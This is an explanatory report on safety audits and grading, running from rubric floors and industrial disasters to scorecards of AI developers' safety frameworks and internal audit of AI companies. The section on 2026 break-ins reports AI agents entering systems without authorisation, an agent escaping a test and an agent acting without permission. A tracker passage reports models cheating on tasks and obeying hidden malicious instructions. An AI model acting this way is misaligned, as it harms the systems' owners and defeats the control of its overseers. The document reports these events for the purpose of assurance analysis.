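| Incident learning | 3 | 4 |
| Internal assurance | 3 | 4 |
| Competence | 4 | 4 |
| Total out of 24 | 18 (75%) | 20 (83.3%) |
| Result without a floor | Fails | Passes |
| Result with a 50% floor | Fails | Fails |

Only the floor stops the company from passing, because management of change still scores 1 out of 4.

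A floor changes where the company looks for its next point, because it must now raise management of change to a 2 to pass. Its rubric defines a 2 as a written procedure that every department follows, so the department that ignores the procedure would have to start using it, which is the improvement the auditors want. If a 2 required only the written procedure, someone could earn it in an afternoon. Transport Canada's minimum for non-punitive reporting has this weakness, because it requires only that a policy exists. A floor therefore prevents gaming only if the minimum score requires practice as well as documents.

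The argument for floors is arithmetic and doesn't depend on any study of accident rates. Their main drawback, as the earlier examples showed, is that borderline companies are wrongly failed more often.

### Friendly and returning auditors

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to report favourably. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants used to choose and pay their own auditors. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and her colleagues had auditors assigned to some plants at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements to check them. Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit,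 and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it how much random assignment alone contributed. Pollution is also easier to check than safety management, since a second engineer can measure the same chimney. It would be harder to distinguish a corrupt auditor from one who honestly disagreed about a grade for hazard identification. Even so, few other ways of improving audits have evidence this good. Outside assignment mainly adds administrative work, and companies can no longer pick an auditor who knows their industry.

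Familiarity may also make auditors more lenient, even without a financial incentive. Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill studied thousands of audits of factories that supply international brands and found that auditors recorded fewer violations at factories they had visited before. Rotating auditors is the obvious remedy, but a new auditor needs time to learn how the site works, and the change makes progress between audits harder to measure, as explained earlier. Replacing one member of a two-person team at each visit would keep some knowledge of the site while bringing in someone new.

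Formal independence may not be enough. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing employees acting on behalf of the FAA did much of the safety analysis that the agency was supposed to oversee. Barkett and colleagues cite a Congressional investigation that found FAA managers overruled their own engineers who raised concerns. Alberta has a milder conflict. According to its government, the associations that train and certify COR auditors also review the audits and co-sign the certificates. An association that found many bad audits would also be finding fault with its own training.

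### Scope that leaves out the danger

Strict, independent and thorough auditors can still miss the main danger if it lies outside the audit's scope. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. BP had often assessed risks at its refineries. But Carolyn Merritt, who chaired the US Chemical Safety Board, said these assessments had focused on personal safety, such as falls and cuts, and not on process safety, which concerns fires, explosions and toxic releases (Claims Journal, 2007).

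Alarms and gauges that could have warned the refinery's operators failed because nobody had repaired them, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2007). A good record on personal safety may have given the managers false confidence.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker, examined BP's process safety audits at its American refineries. It had concerns about the auditors' qualifications, the scope of the audits, BP's reliance on its own staff and the limited review of the audits' findings. The audits focused on whether BP had the management systems the law required, and BP didn't seem to use the audits to find out whether those systems were making its refineries safer.

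Someone other than the managers being audited should therefore set the scope. A regulator could require every refinery audit to cover alarms and pressure relief, or an insurer could choose the topics that concern it most. Texas City is good evidence that a narrow scope is dangerous, but weaker evidence that an outsider would have chosen a better one. Outsiders know less about the site and may insist on covering outdated problems. An outside body could sensibly set the minimum scope, with auditors free to widen it on site. The company could suggest additions but not remove anything.

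### Copied comments

Auditors can take shortcuts too. An auditor who visits 40 similar building firms may start to reuse the same comments, and the firms then get points for things nobody checked. *Writing Quality Audits* (2024), from NSNY, the body that runs COR in Yukon, prohibits both "boiler plating", which it defines as copying all or part of one audit report into another with few changes, and "templating", which it defines as using prewritten notes for several reports.

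Reviewers can easily find copied text with software that compares reports. But matching text doesn't prove that an audit was bad, since two firms may have the same problem, and an auditor can avoid a match by rewording the comment or asking a chatbot to do it. The guidance has two better rules. Comments must give examples specific to the company, and they must not contradict the answers to related questions. Rewording doesn't remove the contradiction if one comment praises daily safety meetings and another records that workers say the meetings don't happen.

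These measures improve the report, but an auditor who writes well could still invent a consistent one. To detect this, a second auditor would have to revisit some sites and repeat part of the audit, as the engineers in Gujarat did. This costs nearly as much as a new audit, so a scheme could afford it for only a small random sample.

### Findings that nobody acts on

At both Longford and Texas City, part of the failure came after the audits. In *Lessons from Longford* (2000), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who gave evidence to the Longford commission, names deficient auditing among the causes of the disaster. He told reporters that the general manager's summary of a major safety audit amounted to saying that everything was fine at Longford. In the news report *Vic Esso failed to learn from previous* (2012), he explains that people don't like to pass on bad news, so "all the bad news gets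 truncated" as each level of management summarises what it hears from below.

Repeated summarising makes this worse, because dangerous faults can be dropped at each level of management. Suppose an audit finds 30 faults, three of them dangerous, and each of four levels independently keeps each dangerous fault in its summary with a probability of 70%. Each dangerous fault then has a $0.7^4$, or 24%, chance of reaching the board. There is about a 44% chance that none of the three reaches it, even if no level leaves out more than a few items.

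The U.S. Chemical Safety Board published more than 20 key documents, including BP's internal safety audits, that had warned about the effects of years of cost-cutting at the Texas City refinery. After BP acquired the refinery in 1999, BP's chief executive ordered a 25% cut in fixed spending across the company's refineries. Merritt said that BP's executives and board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" the process safety audits. If the board never got the audits, auditors should send it the full text. If it got them and did nothing, it needs deadlines and someone outside the company who can see when it misses them.

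Closing a finding can also become a target. A manager can mark "repair alarm" as complete after only ordering the part. Under Lamar University's guide, assessors check about ten completed recommendations from each audit and consider whether anyone independent verified the work. Assessors who check ten would probably notice if a third of the closures were false ($1 - (2/3)^{10} \approx 98\%$), but would miss a single false closure among 50 about 80% of the time.

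The safety researchers Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Drew Rae have studied how audits fail. According to Bateman, of the magazine *Safeguard*, Hutchinson found that audits were poor at detecting the weak signals that warn of disaster, and worked more as a source of comfort than as a way to find serious problems. The Longford summary is consistent with this finding. A long list of minor findings can also provide comfort, because a manager who has replaced 40 missing signatures may feel that the audit has made the plant safer.

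Disaster cases can make audits look less useful than they are. Investigators know afterwards which signals mattered, but auditors have to pick them out from hundreds of others. Disasters are also the cases in which audits failed, so a collection of them leaves out every plant where an auditor found a faulty valve and someone fixed it, and an audit that prevents an explosion seldom leaves a record of having done so. The cases do support checking whether audits lead to repairs that matter. A company could sort its findings by the worst harm each could lead to, then count how many corrective actions changed equipment or working practice and how many changed only documents.

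### When a published metric can be manipulated

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, study gaming mathematically, using the example of an online platform that a regulator judges by how much harmful material it recommends to children. Software gives each item a score from 0 to 1 for how harmful it appears, and the platform passes if the average score of its recommendations stays below a published limit. The platform can show the same item in several forms, for example with a different caption. If two forms get different scores, the platform can lower its average by showing the lower-scoring one, without changing the harm.

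In one invented example, a harmful video scores 0.95 in its original form and 0.15 after changes, which is under the limit of 0.20. A platform could pass by recommending only the changed video, although every recommendation would be harmful.

Burnat and Davidson's remedy is to give every form of an item the highest score that any of its forms receives. The video then counts as 0.95 however the platform presents it. If the rest of the recommendations consist of a harmless item that scores 0.14, the largest share $x$ that the video can have is given by

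$$0.95x + 0.14(1-x) = 0.20$$

so $x$ is about 7.4%. They also prove a general limit. If every harmful item has at least one form that scores $\alpha$ or more, and the limit on the average is $\tau$, the harmful share can't exceed $\tau/\alpha$. In this example $\alpha$ is 0.85, so the limit is 0.20/0.85, or about 24%, whatever the platform does. In 500 randomly generated examples, the remedy cut the harmful share from 100% to an average of 11.6%. But Burnat and Davidson designed the examples to contain this weakness and made up the scores, so the figures don't show how much real platforms could gain.

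The basic result applies to human auditors too. Suppose they would give management of change a 2 if they saw the full register of changes and a 4 if they saw ten tidy folders. The company can then gain two grades by showing them only the folders. The equivalent remedy would be to give the element the lowest score that any presentation would earn, because a high audit score is good whereas a high score for harm is bad. This resembles the lower-score rule for settling disagreements, and it would also fail some sound companies because of one badly kept file.

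The guarantee doesn't carry over to safety audits, because it requires the regulator to publish in advance which forms count as the same item, and nobody could list every way to present a safety management system. It also doesn't cover attempts to influence the rules themselves. But human auditors have an advantage over scoring software, because they can ask why they are being shown folders and demand to see the register.

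According to the paper, high average agreement between graders doesn't limit the error when the audited party chooses the evidence they see. Suppose auditors judge 95% of a refinery's risk assessments correctly and mistake the other 5% for good ones. If they grade a random sample, few of their judgements will be wrong. If the refinery picks the sample and knows which bad assessments look convincing, every judgement could be wrong. Published reliability figures such as kappa, including those in the previous section, are therefore reassuring only if the auditors chose the evidence.

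### Seven proposed safeguards

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) applies some of these ideas to AI safety. It proposes eight research principles, a rubric that scores each from 0 to 2, and seven safeguards against gaming. The safeguards are meant for research claims, such as a claim that a training method makes a model less deceptive, but most would also suit a company audit.

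| Safeguard | What it makes harder | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks of released data and code | Fabricating them | The risk may be worth taking if checks are rare |
| Independent tests of claims chosen by lottery | Keeping a weak claim away from testers | Claims labelled as minor stay out of the lottery |
| Published digital fingerprints of files | Secretly changing a file after release | A false file has a valid fingerprint too |
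| A public list of reported errors | Ignoring known faults | Outsiders can't find faults in files they can't see |
| A log of withheld material | Keeping something secret without giving a reason | The reason may be a poor one |
| Required headings in reports of adversarial tests | Leaving out how limited a test was | Authors can fill the headings with empty text |
| Disclosure of special access to a model | Presenting a result as easy to repeat | Others still can't repeat it |

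Random checks and the lottery are the most valuable safeguards, because someone outside the research team tests whether the claim is true. The others mostly make it easier to see what the team did. Only claims in the top two of four tiers enter the lottery, so a developer that chose its own tier could stay out of it. Navaie argues that a lottery stops developers from avoiding verification by presenting their strongest claims as less important, but that works only if someone else assigns the tiers.

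Random checks deter gaming only if they are frequent enough for the size of the penalty. If gaming brings a gain $G$, the chance of being caught is $q$ and the loss on being caught is $L$, gaming pays on average unless

$$qL > G$$

For the employer whose COR rebate is worth 40,000 dollars, the expected loss from cheating is only 2,000 dollars if checks catch 5% of cheats and each one caught loses 40,000. To deter a manager who cares only about money, the penalty would have to exceed 800,000 dollars, or checks would have to catch far more cheats. Reputation also matters, which is a reason to publish the results of the checks.

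Navaie's rubric also gives the lower score when in doubt, so a paper earns a 2 only with explicit evidence. In a small trial, two people scored three papers separately and reached a weighted kappa of 0.79, which is encouraging but rests on 24 scores. Nobody had a reason to game the trial, because the papers already existed and nothing depended on their scores. Navaie calls the code a proposal, not a validated intervention, and acknowledges that rich organisations could still produce convincing but hollow evidence.

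### The case for checklists

A checklist is good at revealing that a control doesn't exist, although critics of audits often treat checklists as the main cause of box-ticking. The Longford commission found that Esso had never carried out a hazard and operability study of Gas Plant 1. In such a study, engineers go through a plant section by section and ask what would happen if, for example, a flow stopped or a temperature fell too low. Whether every plant has had one is a yes-or-no question that takes little judgement to ask, and two auditors would almost certainly agree on the answer.

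A checklist also sets a minimum that doesn't depend on how persuasive the managers are. An auditor who relies on general impressions may forgive a missing emergency plan at a company that seems well run. A checklist also helps small firms by telling them what to do first. Navaie makes a related argument, that people can't hold researchers to account for practices nobody can observe.

Barkett and colleagues reply that drift happens while people follow the rules, so more rules are unlikely to be enough. They want safety staff who don't answer to the managers responsible for deadlines, and written replies to every safety objection. This is a good argument against relying on checklists alone, but not against having them. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that a hazard study exists, but judging whether the engineers did it well takes expertise.

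Rubrics can use conditions that auditors check with a yes or a no, including some about practice, for the grades up to the floor, and expert judgement for the higher grades. Gaming does less harm when meeting a condition requires real work. If a manager at Longford had ordered the hazard study only to please an auditor, a team of engineers would still have examined what would happen if the pumps stopped.

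## What have outside graders found when they scored AI developers?

One team of researchers scored 12 AI developers' frontier safety frameworks, and none reached 35%. A panel of experts grades companies more broadly, and its best overall grade in July 2026 was a C+. Developers publish most of the evidence that outsiders use to grade them, so they largely control what the graders see.

### A rubric for safety frameworks

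Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, proposed a way to grade these documents when only four companies had published one and another 13 had promised to. Their rubric has seven criteria:

| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| Credibility | Would the framework keep risks acceptable if the company followed it? |
| Robustness | Does it allow for uncertainty? |
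| Feasibility | How hard are the commitments to meet? |
| Compliance | How likely is the company to keep them? |
| Empowerment | Do the staff who carry it out have the power to do so? |
| Transparency | Can outsiders understand the commitments and the reasons for them? |
| External scrutiny | Do third parties examine it? |

Twenty-one indicators make the criteria more concrete. One indicator of credibility is whether the company explains how its tests and safeguards would keep risk acceptable. A framework could include every recommended practice and still deserve a low grade if nobody yet knows how to make a very powerful model safe.

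Some of the criteria conflict. A company that promised to train no new models until it could prove them safe might get an A for credibility, but its feasibility grade would be lower because the promise would be very hard to keep. A company that promised almost nothing would do well on feasibility and badly on credibility. Averaging the two grades would hide this conflict.

Grades run from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). Each grade's definition combines three judgements: how fully the framework meets the criterion, how much room it leaves for improvement, and whether the effort matches the stakes. The definitions of the lower grades are hard to tell apart. The effort is "not commensurate" with the stakes for a D, "clearly not commensurate" for an E and "far from commensurate" for an F.

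Alaga and colleagues acknowledge this problem and five others. Many of the criteria are hard to measure objectively, few people have the expertise to apply them, and the list is probably incomplete. All seven criteria count equally, though some probably matter more. The rubric also doesn't specify which commitments would be desirable, so a company that gets a D may not know what to change.

The paper has sample grades to show how the rubric works, but none for a real company. It suggests that graders use a survey, a Delphi study or an audit with access to confidential information. The choice of method matters most for grading compliance, because a written promise is poor evidence that a company will keep it.

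### Twelve frameworks and 780 scores

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, used much more specific criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). They scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four areas of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. For each of the 780 scores, the team published its reasoning, quotations from the framework and a suggestion for improvement.

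The scale has seven steps: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. The steps are smaller at the ends, partly because the team wanted to distinguish a framework that ignores a topic from one that barely mentions it. Graders who disagree by one step in the middle of the scale therefore end up 25 points apart, compared with 10 at the ends. Stelling and colleagues concede that the boundary between 25% ("partially addressed") and 50% ("moderately addressed") is not always sharp.

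Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The team deliberately chose a standard that no developer was close to meeting, and different criteria would have produced different percentages, so the median doesn't mean that a typical developer controls 18% of its risks.

An imaginary company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on every criterion would score 51% overall. On governance alone it would score 75%, while the median developer scored 20%. A developer that calls a commitment impractical therefore often has to explain why a competitor has already made it. Risk analysis was the weakest area, where even the imaginary company would score only 28%. No developer had defined its risk tolerance as a combination of the severity and likelihood of a disaster.

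Seven of the 12 developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored 0% on internal audit. Microsoft did best, with 50%, because its framework comes under the company's independent internal audit. A company could have a large audit department and still score zero if its framework never mentions the department.

Precise wording also earns points. In its framework, xAI defines the disasters it wants to prevent as those that cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, and it scored 50% for describing its tolerance for risk. Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it, and scored 10%. xAI's version is clearer, but putting a number in a document takes little effort. Stelling and colleagues themselves point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card (a report on a model's tests and limits), although it had committed in its framework to sharing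 test results.

Their method also gives less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will". This is sensible, because it is hard to show that a company broke a promise to consider something. But a company's lawyers could change its score by changing a few verbs, even if its engineers did nothing differently. California's SB 53 gives companies a reason to choose vaguer wording, because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework.

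SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose. G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Its framework may be better because it took expert advice, or it may have scored higher because its advisers knew what SaferAI looks for. A second team with no connection to G42 could show which explanation is right by scoring the same document.

### Grades from a panel of experts

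The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. The institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the Index twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies until 3 June from company documents, safety benchmarks, news reports and a survey, then sorted it under 37 indicators in six domains.

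Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best. They could weight the indicators within a domain as they liked. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averaged the experts' grades in each domain, and then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
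|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
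| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The overall letter grades depend heavily on the institute's practice of rounding down. Anthropic scored 2.66, and a B- requires 2.7. xAI scored 0.65, and a D- requires 0.7. Rounding to the nearest grade would have given Anthropic a B- and xAI a D- instead of an F.

OpenAI's fall from a C+ in the previous edition is just as fragile, since its score only went from 2.31 to 2.28. If four reviewers graded each domain, the overall score would average 24 grades, and lowering three of them by one step would reduce it by about 0.04. The panel also had one new member. The scores are much stronger evidence that OpenAI is ahead of Mistral than that OpenAI got worse.

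The panel could consider some evidence of practice, which the SaferAI team deliberately left out. Meta's whistleblowing policy looked reasonable on paper, but reviewers marked the company down because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other ways. Reviewers depend on journalists, courts or former employees to reveal such evidence. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and often can't tell poor disclosure from poor practice.

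The Index also rewards disclosure. Information sharing is the highest-scoring domain for all three leading companies, and it carries the same weight as risk assessment. One of the domain's ten indicators is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. This second indicator reflects a company's policy views but provides little evidence of how well it controls hazards.

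Disclosure can also attract criticism. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how outside testing related to its own staff's use of new models. It said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, and the Index recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use earlier. Competitors that disclosed nothing avoided this criticism, even if their practice was worse.

Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the Index doesn't suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases open models, which anyone can download and modify. Its objection is fair for some safeguards, since a developer can't easily monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer. But a company that releases open models can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblowing policy, and Mistral has published neither.

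A different approach is to test the models themselves. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker from the start-up Gray Swan that measures how often models cheat on tasks or obey malicious instructions hidden in what they read. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the best at resisting hidden instructions, which succeeded against it 2.3% of the time, but Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time. Such tests don't depend on a company's wording, but they can't show how Google decided that either model was ready for release, which an organisational audit would examine.

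### How closely do the graders agree?

Five companies appear in both sets of results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) is closer in time to the SaferAI scores, so the table includes it too.

| Company | SaferAI score | Index, Winter 2025 | Index, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Meta | 21% | 1.10 | 1.32 |
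| Google DeepMind | 20% | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| xAI | 16% | 1.17 | 0.65 |

The Summer 2026 Index puts nine of the ten possible pairs among the five companies in the same order as SaferAI does. A random ranking would match SaferAI on at least nine pairs only about 4% of the time. The Winter 2025 edition matches SaferAI on eight pairs, and a random ranking would match on at least eight about 12% of the time.

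This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because the graders shared evidence. The institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence for the safety frameworks domain, although the institute's reviewers set their own grades. Both organisations also relied on the same public documents. The American nuclear regulator's boards had a similar weakness, since all their members read the same inspection reports.

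Meta and Google DeepMind are the pair that the two instruments consistently rank in a different order. Stelling and colleagues note that another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. They explain that Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling threats and monitoring released models, while Google DeepMind's uses more optional phrasing. The other scorecards also count areas such as safety research, where Google DeepMind does better. The difference in SaferAI's scores is tiny. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, raising three of them from 25% to 50% would add more than a percentage point to Google DeepMind's score, enough to match or pass Meta's.

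Neither the SaferAI study nor the Index reports inter-rater reliability. At SaferAI, one researcher gave the initial scores in three of the areas and another scored governance. Two more reviewed the results, and the team revised them until few disagreements remained. Because the scores were settled by consensus, the final agreement doesn't show how often graders working separately would give the same score.

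The Future of Life Institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, but it describes one disagreement in its summary. Some reviewers found little to evaluate in the whistleblowing records of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that nobody had reported any retaliation at those companies. The institute could easily publish the grades without names, which would let outsiders calculate how closely the reviewers agreed.

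Those grades would also help show whether differences between domains reflect differences between reviewers. Not every reviewer graded every domain, so existential safety may look like the industry's weakest domain partly because stricter reviewers graded it. Comparing companies within one domain is more reliable if the same people graded them all.

### The 2026 break-ins

In 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google entered real computer systems without authorisation. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic's models had breached three organisations in misconfigured tests dating back to April.

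The four companies that had break-ins are the Index's four highest-ranked. If break-ins happened at four of the nine companies at random, the chance that they would be exactly the top four is 1 in 126, so luck is a poor explanation. Bad grading could explain the pattern, but there are better explanations.

The leading companies have more capable agents and probably run far more of them. A company that runs 100 times as many agents as its competitor and is ten times as careful with each should still expect ten times as many break-ins. Nobody has published the number of agent runs at each company, so the rate of break-ins per run can't be calculated.

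All four companies have better grades for information sharing than the other five, so a break-in at one of the five would be less likely to become public. The Index also records an incident at one of the lower-ranked companies, Alibaba Cloud, in which an agent acted without permission.

The timing of the incidents also makes the comparison harder. The attack on Hugging Face came in July, after the panel had its evidence, so it could test whether the grades predict anything. Some of Anthropic's breaches may have happened before evidence collection closed on 3 June, but the panel couldn't have known about them. The next edition will presumably count all these incidents against the companies, since one indicator covers major safety incidents. A later match between bad grades and bad records would then be partly circular, because the same incidents would affect both.

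Two findings from before the attack on Hugging Face also count slightly in the graders' favour. The SaferAI team found that plans for preventing a loss of control over AI systems were the weakest part of risk treatment, with a median score of 6%, and the Index warned that companies rarely examine the risks of using new models internally. These are only weak evidence that the graders can predict problems, because graders who find weaknesses almost everywhere will usually have mentioned the one that later matters.

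Nine companies and a handful of known break-ins are too few to establish whether the grades predict such incidents. The break-ins do show that a high ranking doesn't guarantee control. For a fairer test, companies would need to report every unauthorised entry under a shared definition, along with the number of agent runs.

### The case for publishing grades anyway

Public grades can be useful even if they don't predict accidents. Alaga and colleagues argue that grading reveals shortcomings, helps regulators develop skills they will need and makes it harder for companies to exaggerate how safe they are. They also hope that companies will compete for better grades. The first argument is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on the scores being accurate. If a table shows that one developer has an executive responsible for risk and nine don't, those nine have a shortcoming to explain even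 if their scores are inaccurate.

Published evidence and reasons also let readers find and correct mistakes. Stelling and colleagues write that nine developers scored 0% on internal audit, but they name only seven, the number given in their summary. They also give G42's internal audit score as 25% in one place and 10% in another. The Index has similar slips, such as giving OpenAI a C in its main table but a C+ for the same score in the text. A company that believes SaferAI misread its framework can point to the quotation and the sentence of reasoning it disputes.

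The Index is harder to correct because it publishes its evidence and some of the reviewers' comments, but not how each reviewer got from the evidence to a grade. A company that gets a D for governance can dispute a fact in the grading sheet without learning whether that fact affected the grade.

### Have companies changed more than their wording?

The clearest change since the grading began is that companies disclose more to the graders. The institute's announcement, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), reported that five leading companies had taken part in its survey for the first time. Five of the nine companies also answered in 2026, though xAI no longer did. The answers give outsiders new information, but a company can fill in a survey without changing how it handles hazards.

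Frameworks also cover more than they did. Google DeepMind added sections on manipulation, misaligned models and internal use. The grades may have encouraged this, but so may the legal deadlines that were approaching in the European Union and the United States. Every leading developer faces both pressures, so there is no ungraded group to compare them with.

Some developers weakened their commitments while outside graders were scoring them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports the panel's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development. SaferAI had given Anthropic's policy on halting development 50%, the joint highest mark, but Anthropic replaced that version of the policy in February 2026. The new version only commits Anthropic to consider a pause, depending on what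 its competitors do.

Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks nevertheless rose from a C+ to a B- between the two editions of the Index. One reviewer wrote that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the panel also judged its framework the most detailed of the five published by the graded companies. Averaging has the same effect here as in the earlier example of a company with poor management of change. Detail on threats and responsibilities can make up for a weaker promise to stop, even though stopping is what matters when the other safeguards aren't good enough. A minimum required score for the pause commitment would have kept the grade down.

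xAI made its framework less precise. According to Stelling and colleagues, its draft named specific levels of dangerous capability. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's levels for hacking, and the final framework, published the next month, left those levels out.

Meta is the company most likely to have really improved. Of the eight companies graded in both editions, it was the only one whose overall score rose, and the panel credits it with more internal and external testing and a more detailed framework. But reviewers link its new attitude to risk to a change of leadership, and nothing in the Index shows that Meta's grades played a part. The other seven companies' scores fell, which doesn't prove that they became less safe. Anthropic and OpenAI both dropped from a B to a C+ for risk assessment, although the panel says they maintained their testing. The reviewers may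 expect more now that the models are more dangerous.

Future editions of the Index could check whether companies act on its recommendations. Some of these concern only wording or formal powers. For example, if OpenAI amended its framework so that its leaders could no longer override its safety advisers, anyone could read the new text. It would be harder to check whether OpenAI assesses the risks of internal use before its staff start using a model widely, because the dates of the assessment and of staff access are in OpenAI's own records.

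## Could an AI developer's own auditors score it credibly?

An auditor who worked for OpenAI could look up when its staff started using a new model and when anyone assessed that model's risks. Banks and listed companies already have internal auditors, but they pay these auditors themselves and usually keep the findings private. An AI developer's board could learn a lot from its own auditors' scores, but the public would have little reason to trust the scores until someone independent had repeated part of the work.

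### A chief audit executive and a plan

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) adapts the usual methods of internal auditing to AI. A chief audit executive would lead the auditors and report to the board.

The executive starts with a register of rated risks. For each risk, the auditors trace how it could lead to harm and list the controls along the way. If the risk is that criminals use a model for a cyberattack, the controls include the test that should reveal the model's hacking ability, the filter that should block dangerous answers, the monitoring of customers and the decision whether to release the model. The executive proposes which controls to audit over the next 12 months, and the board approves the plan. Gomez and colleagues' sample plan allots 100 days each to the hacking tests and the filters, and 80 to incident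 response. Those three audits total 280 working days, more than one auditor can work in a year.

Such a plan can go out of date quickly. The sample register from December 2025 lists five risks, including spies stealing a model and staff misusing an unreleased one, but not an AI agent breaking out of a test, which happened at OpenAI seven months later. A real register would be longer than this illustration, but the omission supports Gomez and colleagues' advice that developers update the plan during the year, for example every quarter.

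The audits themselves fall into three levels:

| Level | Typical question | How soon the answer goes out of date | What the auditors could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the filter still block dangerous answers when people try to trick it? | Soonest | Thieves could copy the model and remove the filter |
| System | Would staff notice misuse, and could they stop it? | Later | How dangerous the model is |
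| Governance | Who can approve a release, and who can stop one? | Last | Controls that exist but don't work |

Governance audits are the cheapest, so a developer might be tempted to do no others. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but it didn't fix known weaknesses in its software, and attackers exploited them in 2017.

Auditors can judge what a developer intends from its organisation charts and policies, but to judge what it does they need sensitive information from interviews, incident records and system logs. Some audits also require access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Gomez and colleagues suggest that most auditors see only ordinary company records, while a few technical specialists examine the weights in a "clean room", a computer system with no outside network and no way to copy files. If the developer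 refuses access even on those terms, the auditors should offer only "limited assurance" and explain what they couldn't check.

High-risk areas in other industries are usually audited once a year. AI developers release a major model about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would miss two or three releases in a row. Auditing everything every quarter would exhaust the auditors and the people they interview. A better arrangement is to audit governance yearly, audit models after major changes, and use software to check fast-changing systems continuously. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a rud.is blog post, says Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap involving its classifiers (software that detects dangerous requests or answers) that it hadn't noticed earlier. If software could have detected the gap, a daily check might have found it within a day.

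### One audit of management of change

Suppose a developer's internal auditors examine management of change. Their criterion requires the developer to assess the risks of every change to a model, its tools or its safeguards before the change takes effect. They use the chemical plant's rubric from earlier, in which a 2 out of 4 requires a written procedure that every department follows. The floor is also 2.

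The auditors start with the version history, the automatic record of every edit to the developer's code and settings, because the safety team's list of changes would omit any that nobody assessed. The history contains 240 changes over six months, and the safety team's list contains 212. The auditors read all 28 that are missing from the list. Nineteen affected only things like page layout, but nine loosened a filter that blocks dangerous answers.

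They also draw 30 changes at random from the safety team's list. Someone assessed the risks before 27 of the changes and after the other three. Because the sample is small, the share of late assessments across the whole list could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. Finally, as Gomez and colleagues recommend, the auditors compare the digital fingerprint of each model that passed its safety tests with that of the model customers use. All the fingerprints match, so nobody swapped or altered a model after testing.

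The team that maintains the filters was responsible for all nine missing assessments. Its engineers explained in interviews that an assessment takes three days, whereas customers complain within hours when a filter blocks a harmless question. Their manager had been treating the filter changes as bug fixes.

Each auditor writes down a score before they talk. One gives a 2, because about 96% of the changes that mattered are on the safety team's list. The other gives a 1, because one team ignores the procedure. The anchor requires every department to follow it, so the score is 1, which is below the floor. The report to the board includes this entry:

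| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Score | 1 out of 4 |
| Finding | The filter team loosened a safety filter nine times in six months without a risk assessment |
| Cause | The procedure takes three days and has no emergency route |
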